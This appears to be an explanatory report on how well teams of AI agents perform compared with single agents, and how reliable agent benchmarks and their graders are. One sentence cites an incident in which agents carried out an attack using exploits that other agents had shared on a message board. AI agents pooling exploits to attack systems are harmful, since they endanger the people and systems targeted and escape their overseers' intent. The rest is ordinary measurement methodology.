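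Park and colleagues saw this kind of relay in a packing task, in which agents write a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most other pieces, but its program was too slow to help much. Another agent read the message and, from that alone, built a version fast enough to use. A third then gave extra credit for touching the walls. The team filled 94.5% of the rectangle on average, compared with 88.3% for the best of 60 single agents. This team was the best of 20 teams of three, so both groups had 60 agents in total, and both had the same three hours.

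A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents also set a record for the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. After 96 hours, the team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best known human solution and 3,160 for the best of four agents working separately. These are the best runs, so they show what a team can achieve, not how well a typical team does.

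### Enough compute and a clear measure of progress

Communication puts a team at a disadvantage at first. In the digit task, the team trailed the separate agents for about an hour. In ARC-AGI-3, the separate agents were ahead until each agent had produced about 400,000 tokens.

To test the effect of compute, Park and colleagues changed the number of moves the agents could make in two games. When five agents had to share the moves normally allowed to one, they did worse than a single agent and solved neither game. When each agent had the full allowance, the team did better than a single agent with five times the usual number of moves. On LP85, that single agent cleared the early levels in at most 10% of runs, compared with 65% for the team.

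The agents also need to know which results are worth copying. In ARC-AGI-3 they can see when they clear a level, and in the packing and digit tasks they can request a score as often as they like. They get no such feedback in Terminal-Bench 2.0, because the official grader runs only after they have finished. On that benchmark, a single agent passed 52.5% of tasks and a team of two passed 60.7%. Two agents working separately passed 62.4%, counting every task that at least one of them passed.

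Park and colleagues count this as a case where communication doesn't help, but the 62.4% applies only if somebody can tell afterwards which of the two attempts is right. A user without a reliable test would have to pick one, and two separate attempts might then be little better than a single agent. For that user, the team's gain of 8 points could justify a second agent. The comparison also includes only two runs of the team.

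The scaffold used by Kim and colleagues joined the agents' answers together without choosing between them, which helps explain why independent teams did so badly in their study. Park and colleagues instead kept the best result. Separate agents are a strong alternative to a team only if a grader or a person can pick out the good attempt.

When a grader can score every attempt, it may be best to run several teams and keep the highest-scoring result. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) allotted 100 agents to each of 12 long tasks, such as writing formal proofs. Ten teams of ten, with only the best team's result kept, beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the tasks. They also beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where that comparison was made. Each team usually does better than a separate agent, and running several teams gives more chances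 of a good result than running one large team.

### More agents or more reasoning?

A developer can also spend money on having one agent reason for longer. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares this with using a team on Vibe Code Bench, in which agents build complete web applications. The company, which tests AI models, ran GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium and maximum reasoning effort. In a team, a lead agent could pass parts of the work to up to five others at once. The score is the average share of tests passed across 50 applications.

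| Model and effort | Single agent | Team | Change in points (95% interval) | Cost per app, single and team | Minutes, single and team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | +7.3 (2.3 to 12.4) | $1.22, $3.07 | 12, 12 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | +1.4 (−1.7 to 4.5) | $4.82, $8.54 | 38, 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | −0.3 (−3.2 to 2.5) | $4.08, $9.10 | 20, 27 |
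| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | +3.4 (−1.4 to 8.3) | $23.77, $122 | 75, 174 |

The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as a single agent, and the only statistically significant gain was Sol's at medium effort. The result for Opus at maximum effort is uncertain because the interval includes both a small loss and a gain of 8 points. Even if the true gain were 3 points, the team would cost about $98 more per application.

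The weakest single agent gained the most from working in a team, as Kim and colleagues would predict, but it already scored 77.6% alone. Their 45% threshold doesn't carry over to this benchmark, which gives partial credit for unfinished applications.

More reasoning raised Sol's solo score by 11 points, more than a team added at medium effort, but it cost more than the team and took three times as long. Extra reasoning made no significant difference for Opus. Changing the model may be the better choice, because a single Opus agent at medium effort scored slightly higher than Sol's team at maximum effort and cost less than half as much.

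The two models also ran their teams differently. Sol's lead agent divided the application within minutes, let the others work in parallel and tested the result itself. Opus's lead agent usually planned how the parts would fit together, then used builders and testers in successive waves, so its teams were slower than its single agents. Most of the extra cost came from the model rereading each agent's record, which is sent back with every request.

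A team may also do better for reasons that have little to do with teamwork. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Zhang (2026) had agents build whole programs from a specification. Teams scored only 1 to 5 points higher than a single agent, at up to 3.8 times the cost, though they gained more on hard tasks. In some tasks, agents could run a finished version of the program to see how it behaved. When one sentence told a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent to start by doing this, it recovered most of the team's advantage on hard tasks. The advantage was smaller with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which checks more of its own work without being told to.

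Zhang also found that a single agent made faster early progress if it periodically restarted with an empty record. Each member of a team starts with an empty record, so some of the apparent benefit of working together may come only from starting afresh.

Teams can become unnecessary as models get stronger, but weaker models don't always benefit from them either. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) tested six kinds of team with GPT-4.1, a much older model, under the same conditions as a single agent. At most one kind did better than the single agent, and the other five trailed it by 2.6 to 11.3 points. A weak model has more room to improve, but it may also be too weak to run a team.

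Adding agents stops helping at some point. In tests by Kim and colleagues with up to nine agents, teams running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in web development, the number of tokens used per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. Token use doesn't show which team built the best software.

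### Searching, coding and deciding in large groups

Experiments by Anthropic show that the benefit of a team depends heavily on the task, even when the agents come from one company. In the first, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. They could share advice on a forum and review each other's findings. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each searching an assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million.

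The group found about three times as many flaws per token as the separate agents, but it could look anywhere, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the areas assigned to them. Within those areas, the two methods found about the same number per token, so most of the measured advantage came from choosing where to search. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both would find more than using either alone. The model also mattered, as a group running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

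The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which agents carried out an attack using exploits that other agents had shared on a message board. So benchmarks may understate what agents do together in other settings.

Writing software together is harder than searching for flaws, because one agent's change can break another's, while a missed flaw doesn't disrupt another agent's search. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a browser-based fantasy game. It measured how many of the agents' proposed changes became part of the shared program and how much the agents worked on the same files.

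With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, but most conflicted with other work and were never added. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent worked in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Giving the agents fixed roles or a chief executive made little difference.

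All of these ways of working produced only bad games. A high acceptance rate can also mean that agents avoided collaborating, which may be sensible when the parts are separate but doesn't help when two parts have to fit together.

Similar agents also tend to make the same choices, so a group of them offers less variety than it could. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their copy of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, more than half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program, although they could have agreed to build different things.

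In the last experiment, four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts that all of them knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

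A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, whichever model it ran on. So the other models could weigh the evidence, but their groups either never discussed the decisive facts or gave them too little weight against the apparent consensus. A group therefore adds little to this kind of decision when one agent can see everything. If the facts have to stay with different agents, the choice of model matters far more than it does for a single agent with all the facts.

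## How much of the difference between models is measurement error?

Most differences between models are much smaller than the one in Anthropic's voting experiment, and some would disappear or reverse if researchers repeated the test with another scaffold or a corrected grader.

The share of score variation that is measurement error depends on whether the scores are used to rank models or complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nearly 30,000 runs from nine agent benchmarks. Measurement error made up at most about 7% of the variation when they ranked complete systems, but between 16% and 85%, depending on the benchmark, when they ranked the models themselves.

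### What goes into a score

Suppose many research teams each pick a model at random and test it with their own scenarios, scaffold and grader. Their scores will spread out. If the causes act independently, the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) is a sum:

V(score) = V(model) + V(scenarios) + V(match) + V(scaffold) + V(prompt) + V(partner) + V(grader) + V(chance)

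- V(model) comes from lasting differences between models. It is the only part that a ranking of models should reflect.
- V(scenarios) comes from how hard the chosen scenarios happen to be.
- V(match) arises because some models suit some scenarios. Two equally good models can get different scores if the test has more of what one of them does well.
- V(scaffold) covers scaffolds that help every model and scaffolds that help some models more than others.
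- V(prompt) comes from the wording of the instructions. In the maze benchmark, Cohere's Command A sometimes gave the code word for reaching the goal too early, and Davidson and colleagues could not rule out that their prompts clashed with hidden instructions from some models' developers.
- V(partner) depends on who the other agent is and who speaks first.
- V(grader) comes from mistakes in the grading program, the language model that judges the run or the answer key.
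- V(chance) is what remains when researchers repeat exactly the same test.

A hard scenario or a poorly designed scaffold doesn't change the difference between two models' scores if it lowers both equally, but it distorts the comparison if it favours one model. Suppose model A scores 60% in one scaffold and 50% in another, while model B scores 50% and 60%. Both models and both scaffolds average 55%, but a test with only one scaffold would show one model leading by 10 points. *MedicalHarness* (2026) separates the effects shared by all models from those that favour particular models by running every model in every scaffold several times.

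### Calculating the margin of error

If an agent passes a share p of n independent runs, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For an agent that passes 50 of 100 scenarios, one run each, the standard error is √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, so the interval is about 10 points either way. A comparison of two such agents contains the error from both scores. Its standard error is √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071, which gives a margin of about 14 points.

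Claims about collaboration need even more data. Comparing two models' collaboration gaps, or how much each loses by working in a team, requires four scores, because each model must be tested alone and in a team. If each score comes from 100 runs with about 50% success, the margin of error on the difference between the two gaps is about 20 points. In CooperBench, which has 652 tasks, it is about 7 points. The gaps of 20, 21 and 22 points for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2 are therefore too close to rank.

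Giving both models the same scenarios can narrow the margin. Suppose A passes 55 of 100 scenarios and B passes 45, with these results:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 40 | 15 |
| A fails | 5 | 40 |

If the two models had taken different scenarios, A's 10-point lead would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Because they took the same scenarios, only the 20 where their results differ affect the comparison. A did better on 15 of these and B on 5, so the standard error is √(15 + 5 − (15 − 5)² / 100) / 100 = 0.044. The margin of error is therefore 8.5 points, and A's lead is statistically significant. Wang (2025) recommends making this paired comparison for every pair of models in a test in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

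Running the same few scenarios many times is a poor substitute for having more scenarios. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of passing each scenario in one half of all possible scenarios and a 10% chance of passing each one in the other half, so its true average pass rate is 50%. The table shows the margin of error, in percentage points either way, for three ways of testing this agent.

| Test | Score on these exact scenarios | Score on similar scenarios in general |
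|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios, one run each | 5.9 | 9.8 |
| 10 scenarios, 10 runs each | 5.9 | 25.5 |
| 10 scenarios, 1,000 runs each | 0.6 | 24.8 |

The thousand runs show almost exactly how well the agent does on those ten scenarios, but seven of the ten may happen to be easy. MAMUBench's clinic results have a similar limitation. They come from up to 480 runs per model and arrangement, but Paliskara and colleagues built the 24 scenarios around only 12 medical situations. As evidence about clinics in general, these results are closer to 12 examples than to 480.

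Even these margins may be too narrow. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* found that results from repeated tests on Toolathlon, an agent benchmark, varied more than the simple formula predicts, so the usual intervals substantially understated the uncertainty. The ranking of the agents hardly changed.

### Differences between identical runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' scores vary by chance. They ran three models in two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The best and worst scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model should always choose the likeliest token, didn't help, because small rounding differences on the servers can still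 change which token ranks as likeliest.

A small difference in wording can change whether an agent passes a task. In two runs on the same task, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens. The wording then diverged slightly, and the agent searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. It passed when it searched the directory, but when it searched only the file, it put its change in the wrong place and failed.

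To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

15.7 × (s / d)²

runs of the whole benchmark per agent, where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference. With the typical s of 1.5 points, that means 9 runs to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points from a single run. And these repeats only show which agent is better on those 500 tasks.

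A model's overall score can be stable across repeated tests while its results on individual scenarios vary widely. In *AgentLens* (2026), GLM-5.1's overall score had a standard deviation of less than 1 point out of 100 across five identical tests, yet 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. In *WatchPoint* (2026), two tests that should have been identical gave different verdicts on 113 of 980 tasks, and the score for one software project went from 30% to zero. A model's results on one category of scenarios are therefore much less reliable than its overall score.

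### Why teams cost more to measure

When two agents talk, a small change in one agent's message can change its partner's reply, which changes the first agent's next step. Davidson and colleagues write that non-determinism "explodes" in these repeated exchanges. To limit the problem, they collected at least 100 runs for each same-model pair and generated the mazes from fixed random seeds to compare models fairly.

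A pass-or-fail result varies most when passing and failing are equally likely, and randomness in the conversation brings more scenarios close to that point. In MAMUBench's group orders, nearly half of the failed Opus 5 team runs succeeded when the researchers repeated them. The randomness also makes it less useful to give two models the same scenarios, because their results are less correlated.

Each run also uses many tokens, because an agent rereads the whole conversation every time it replies. If messages average K tokens and there are T turns, the agent reads an average of K(T − 1) / 2 tokens per turn. With 50 turns of 100 tokens, that is 2,450 tokens per turn and about 122,500 over the run. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total.

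Real tasks use far more tokens. One pass through MAMUBench's 74 scenarios with an Opus 5 peer-to-peer team takes about 3.4 billion. Running all the arrangements once, one after another, takes 5.4 billion tokens and about 370 hours. At 20 runs per scenario, the peer-to-peer team alone would use 68 billion tokens, and halving the margin of error from chance would take four times as many.

Large experiments also lose runs. In the shared-budget environment, Paliskara and colleagues dropped 101 of the 500 Opus 5 peer-to-peer runs because calls to the model kept failing, including every run of three scenarios. They lost 124 of 160 runs for Sonnet 5 teams of eight in one of the arrangements with a team lead. Runs with more calls are more likely to fail, so the surviving runs may not be typical. The models also ran at different reasoning settings. For both reasons, small differences between the models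 may not reflect differences in ability.

### How much depends on the scaffold

To estimate how reliably a benchmark ranks models, Hardy and colleagues calculate

reliability = V(model) / (V(model) + V(match)/n + V(fit)/s + V(rest)/(n × s))

Here n is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. V(fit) is the part of the scaffold's effect that differs between models, and V(rest) is the remaining variation. A reliability of 1 means all the variation in the models' average scores reflects lasting differences between them.

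Adding tasks shrinks V(match)/n and V(rest)/(n × s) but leaves V(fit)/s unchanged. If V(fit) is as large as V(model) and a benchmark uses two scaffolds, its reliability cannot exceed 1 / (1 + ½) = 0.67, however many tasks it has. On the nine benchmarks, unlimited extra tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites and already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

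Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models. On the same 0-to-1 scale, agreement was 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. These estimates are rough because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost zero to 0.58.

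Spreading the tasks over more benchmarks helps when ranking models on agent work in general. For the same number of tasks, using all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the estimated reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The full set costs more than $47,000 to run, but about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for around $8,100. The reliability formula has no term for a partner, so a test of collaboration would need further runs with different partners.

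Direct comparisons of scaffolds can themselves be noisy. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on tau-bench, in which agents handle customer-service requests from a simulated user. Changing only the scaffold lowered GPT-4o's score from 67% to 40%. But each score comes from one attempt at each of 15 tasks, so the difference is four tasks. The same scaffold came last for all three models, which is stronger evidence that scaffolds affect scores.

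The scaffold doesn't always matter this much. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) tested agents in eight scientific environments and found that the choice of model explained more of the variation than the scaffold did. This may partly depend on which models researchers compare. If some are much stronger than others, V(model) is large and the ranking stays the same when the scaffold changes, but if the models are close, a small scaffold effect can reorder them.

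### Graders and answer keys

A faulty grader can create a difference between two agents that perform equally well. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found an example of this on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), the source of the nine benchmarks above. HAL ran nine models on tau-bench's airline tasks in two scaffolds, one written for the benchmark and one for general use. On the 41 tasks that involve looking up or changing data in the airline's database, the general scaffold scored 13 points lower.

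The grader runs only when a conversation formally ends, and the general scaffold often finished with a message that didn't formally end it. As a result, the grader checked 98% of the runs in the specialised scaffold but only 51% of those in the general one, and HAL recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the unchecked runs by the benchmark's own rule, the general scaffold's score rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap between the scaffolds. The correction also reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise rankings among the 27 sets of runs.

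HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning, but the old scores were still posted in early November 2026. Hardy and colleagues also used HAL's results for this benchmark, so some of the scaffold effect they found on it probably comes from the grader.

Most of the gain in Liu's corrected scores came from tasks in which the agent only has to look something up. On tasks that require a change to the database, the general scaffold's score rose only from 28% to 33%. The gain on lookup tasks is less reliable because the grader passes any run that leaves the database unchanged. *Veritas* (2026) identifies 24 airline tasks like this in the newer tau²-bench, where an agent that does nothing passes just as a correct one does.

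Updating a grader can also change results. A new version of tau²-bench changed the criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. When Liu regraded 800 saved runs under the new criteria, 77 verdicts changed, and GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. In another part of the benchmark, the regrading program misread how four sets of runs had been recorded, which lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points. The program still printed these scores as ordinary results.

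In an earlier check of the original tau-bench, Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the answer key and ambiguous instructions. These are not the 24 tasks in *Veritas*. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore used only the other 26 tasks in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and the agents they tested scored much higher on these than on the full set.

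Faulty tasks can hide a real difference between models. Suppose two models pass 80% and 60% of the sound tasks, and both fail every faulty one. If 24 of 50 tasks are faulty, their scores fall to about 42% and 31%, and the difference shrinks from 20 points to about 10. Removing the faulty tasks restores the 20-point difference but leaves only 26 tasks. With one run of each, the margin of error on that difference is about 24 points, so the benchmark needs new tasks to separate the two models.

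An answer key can't always be corrected. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), which repairs a benchmark for data-processing agents, asked experts to check 30 disputed columns of answers. The experts agreed only 57.8% of the time, so the paper removed the columns.

### Checks before calling a model the better collaborator

A reader can check most of these problems from a paper's methods and appendices:

- Did each model also take the test alone?
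- Is the lead larger than the margin for the difference between the models, and does that margin allow for the choice of scenarios?
- Does the lead depend on one scenario? *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a lead of 0.054 across a group of tasks in which a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300.
- Does the model stay ahead in another scaffold, with other partners and at a comparable reasoning setting?
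- How many of each model's runs did the grader score, and how many did the researchers drop?
- Did the same version of the grader score every model, and has anyone checked the answer key?
- What would an agent that does nothing score?

GPT-5's lead over o3 in the maze passes several of these checks. Both models score almost perfectly alone, and the 31-point gap between their pairs is well above the margin of about 10 points. Davidson and colleagues also found no sign that the grader favoured particular models. But each model was paired only with a copy of itself, and mazes are only one kind of task.

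GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 in CooperBench is much weaker evidence of a real difference. The pass rate for GPT-5 pairs was 2 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The true margin is probably wider, because the tasks come from only 12 software libraries and many reuse the same features.

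## What do the differences show about the reliability of agents?

A real lead on a benchmark means that one model succeeds more often than another, but it doesn't show whether either model would do the same job correctly twice. Five models that score 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80% might each solve exactly the same scenarios on every run. Five models that all score 50% might each have an even chance of passing or failing any scenario each time they try it. Large differences between models therefore don't prove that any one model is unreliable, and only repeated runs of the same scenarios can show whether it is.

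### Equal averages, unequal consistency

The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, which counts only success in all of k attempts. *WRIT* (2026), which trains agents for conversations with users, gives the standard way to estimate it. If an agent solves a scenario in c of n runs, the estimate for that scenario is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The benchmark score is the average over all scenarios. For example, an agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 runs has 28 possible pairs of runs, and in 15 of them both runs succeed, so its pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%.

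Rabanser and colleagues use a different measure, outcome consistency, which is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the agent solves the task. A task that the agent always solves scores 1, and so does one that it never solves. A task that it solves half the time scores 0.

Two agents with the same average can be at opposite ends of this scale:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
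|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Always solves the same six tasks in ten | Solves every task 60% of the time |
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| pass^5 | 60% | 8% |

Agent B scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04 on every task, and its chance of succeeding five times in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A user can learn which tasks not to give agent A, but has to check all of agent B's work.

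The two measures are closely related. Multiplying out the square gives

outcome consistency = 1 − 4 × (pass^1 − pass^2),

so anyone can work out an agent's outcome consistency from published pass^k figures. The table does this for some of the models in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial auditing that ran each model eight times. (The published figures have only two decimals, so the last column could be off by about 0.04.)

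| Model | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.76 |

Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have about the same average score, but Gemini solved 18% of the tasks in all eight runs, while Kimi solved almost none that consistently. Even Opus 5.5, the best model, solved 87% of the tasks at least once but only 44% in all eight runs.

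A model's consistency also depends on the test. GPT-6 Astra is the least consistent model in the table, but it ranked higher on consistency than on average success in another study. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each model 20 times on 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average success (58.3%) and second on pass^20, the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs (46.9%, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 47.5%). Kimi K3 was again inconsistent. It solved 94% of the tasks at least once, the most of any model, but its pass^20 was 17.6%.

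Scores from these two benchmarks are not directly comparable, because *One Success Isn't Reliability* estimates pass^20 by raising each task's success rate to the 20th power, which gives higher scores. A task solved in 19 of 20 runs counts as 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 instead of zero. GPT-5.2 gets 11.8% with this method, although it solved only 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) in every run.

### The four dimensions of reliability

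Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. This definition is hard to apply to an agent, which may face almost any request and can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability still needs a definition of failure, a stated range of conditions and evidence. They add that the evidence may no longer be valid when somebody changes the model, prompt or tools.

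Rabanser and colleagues use twelve metrics to measure four qualities that recur in the safety standards of fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They don't try to estimate a single probability of failure.

Besides outcomes, consistency covers whether an agent takes the same kinds of action each time, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time and money. An agent that needs 1,000 tokens for a job one day and 50,000 for the same job the next is hard to budget for, even if it succeeds both times.

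Robustness is the agent's success rate under altered conditions divided by its normal success rate, with a maximum of 1. The three alterations are requests worded differently, faults in the tools, and harmless changes of format, such as a date written another way. If an agent's success rate falls from 60% to 48% when users word their requests differently, its score is 0.8.

Predictability depends on how well the agent can judge its own work. After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. Good calibration means it is right on about 80% of the tasks it rates 80. Good discrimination means it gives higher ratings to the tasks it got right than to those it got wrong. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and rates every task 70 is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user decide which results to check.

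The main predictability score, based on a measure called the Brier score, rewards both qualities:

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the agent's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always reports 70% confidence scores 0.79. An agent that succeeds equally often but reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong scores 0.97.

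Safety has a narrow meaning here, namely how often the agent breaks the rules of its job and how much harm this does:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves safety out. An agent that causes the worst possible harm in 1% of tasks would still have a safety score of 0.99, and averaging that with other scores would hide the danger.

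### What repeated tests of 15 models found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 sound airline tasks from tau-bench and 165 questions from GAIA. GAIA is an older benchmark than Gaia2 and requires agents to search the web, read files and combine what they find. Each agent did every task five times. They then repeated the tests with reworded requests, tool faults and altered formats, using one scaffold for each benchmark.

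Success rates rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench, where an agent has a fixed set of tools, and hardly at all on GAIA. No model had high outcome consistency on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders.

With only five runs, an erratic agent can look more consistent than it is. The measured outcome consistency for each task exceeds the true value by an average of 4p(1 − p)/5. Agent B from the earlier example would score about 0.23 on average instead of 0.04. The real consistency of these models is therefore probably lower than the published figures.

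Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. But an agent that fails every time also gets a perfect consistency score. An agent with an average success rate of 10% can't score below (2 × 0.1 − 1)² = 0.64, however erratic it is, while one with an average of 50% can score zero. Smaller models may therefore owe some of their consistency to repeated failure. The researchers make a similar point about GAIA's hardest questions, where some models became more consistent, probably because they nearly always failed. Comparing models with similar success rates would help separate the two explanations.

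Newer models are better calibrated, especially Anthropic's, though nearly all the models remained badly overconfident on tau-bench. Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence ratings separate its good results from its bad ones, has not improved in the same way. On GAIA it barely changed, and some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On tau-bench, only the ratings from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were of much use for picking out the good results.

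The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each request as a hurried person might type it, for example "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" in place of a complete question. Most leading models coped well with the reworded requests on tau-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. This may be because a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead the agent to run a different web search, while the airline tools in tau-bench leave fewer ways to go wrong.

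Most models scored close to the maximum for coping with tool faults, but the test seems to have been mild. It triggers a fault in 20% of tool calls. According to the published pseudocode, however, the test software then retries the call up to three times by itself, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021,

or about 2% of calls, would then return an error to the agent.

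The newest models also broke fewer of the airline's rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that agents will become reliable anyway as models improve. An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and it can be fully confident every time without being wrong.

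Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that benchmark builders keep writing harder ones. Two imperfect models with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. One may fail on the same tasks every time, so a developer can find those tasks and either fix the failures or keep the tasks away from the agent, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

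The results from *FinancialAuditBench* partly support both sides. The two models with the highest average success also had the highest pass^8, the chance of solving a task eight times in a row, so capability does help. But GPT-6 Astra had a lower pass^8 than Gemini 3.8 Flash, even though its average success was 16 points higher. An agent also has to be very capable to be reliable. If all tasks are equally hard for it, it needs a 99% success rate to have a 95% chance of solving a task five times in a row.

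How much reliability matters depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. A coding assistant that succeeds nine times out of ten can be very useful to a programmer who reads everything it writes, but the same success rate may be unacceptable for an agent that issues refunds on its own. Consistency can also be undesirable, as when a brainstorming assistant produces the same list every time.

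### From one agent to a team

GAIA and tau-bench test one agent at a time, and Rabanser and colleagues leave teams to future work. A team's reliability depends on how reliable its members are and on whether they fail at the same time.

Suppose 16 agents each do one part of a job, every part has to be right, and each agent has a 95% chance of success. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

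0.95¹⁶ = 0.44.

To give the team a 95% chance, each agent would need to succeed 99.7% of the time.

Copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently. If a team needs all 16 copies to succeed and each copy fails on 5% of jobs, the team's success rate could range from 1 − 16 × 0.05 = 20%, if no two copies ever fail on the same job, to 95%, if they all fail on exactly the same jobs. If 3% of jobs contained something that misled every copy, and each copy's other failures were independent, the team would succeed about 70% of the time.

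So shared errors help a team in which everybody has to be right. They do the opposite when agents back each other up, for example when one agent reviews another's work. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, illustrate this with two judgments that are each wrong 20% of the time:

| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Job fails if either judgment is wrong | 36% | 20% |
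| Job fails only if both are wrong | 4% | 20% |

With fully shared errors, a second opinion adds nothing.

Copies of the same model seem to share most of their errors. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of one small Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one did. If each copy failed 20% of the time, for example, both would fail in about 19% of missions, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the correlation between the agents' failures. Choosing one from another company made no significant further difference. The 90% figure comes from a single small model, so it may not apply to stronger ones.

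Beaumaster and Schrater tested whether better models make better backups for each other. They showed five models the opening rounds of 250 four-player Hanabi games, in which each player followed one of two hinting conventions, and asked which convention each player used. Three copies of a model judged each player, and a player counted as completely misread only if all three were wrong. The table covers the players for whom the opening rounds gave some evidence of their convention.

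| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three wrong | 16% | 9% |
| All three wrong if errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |

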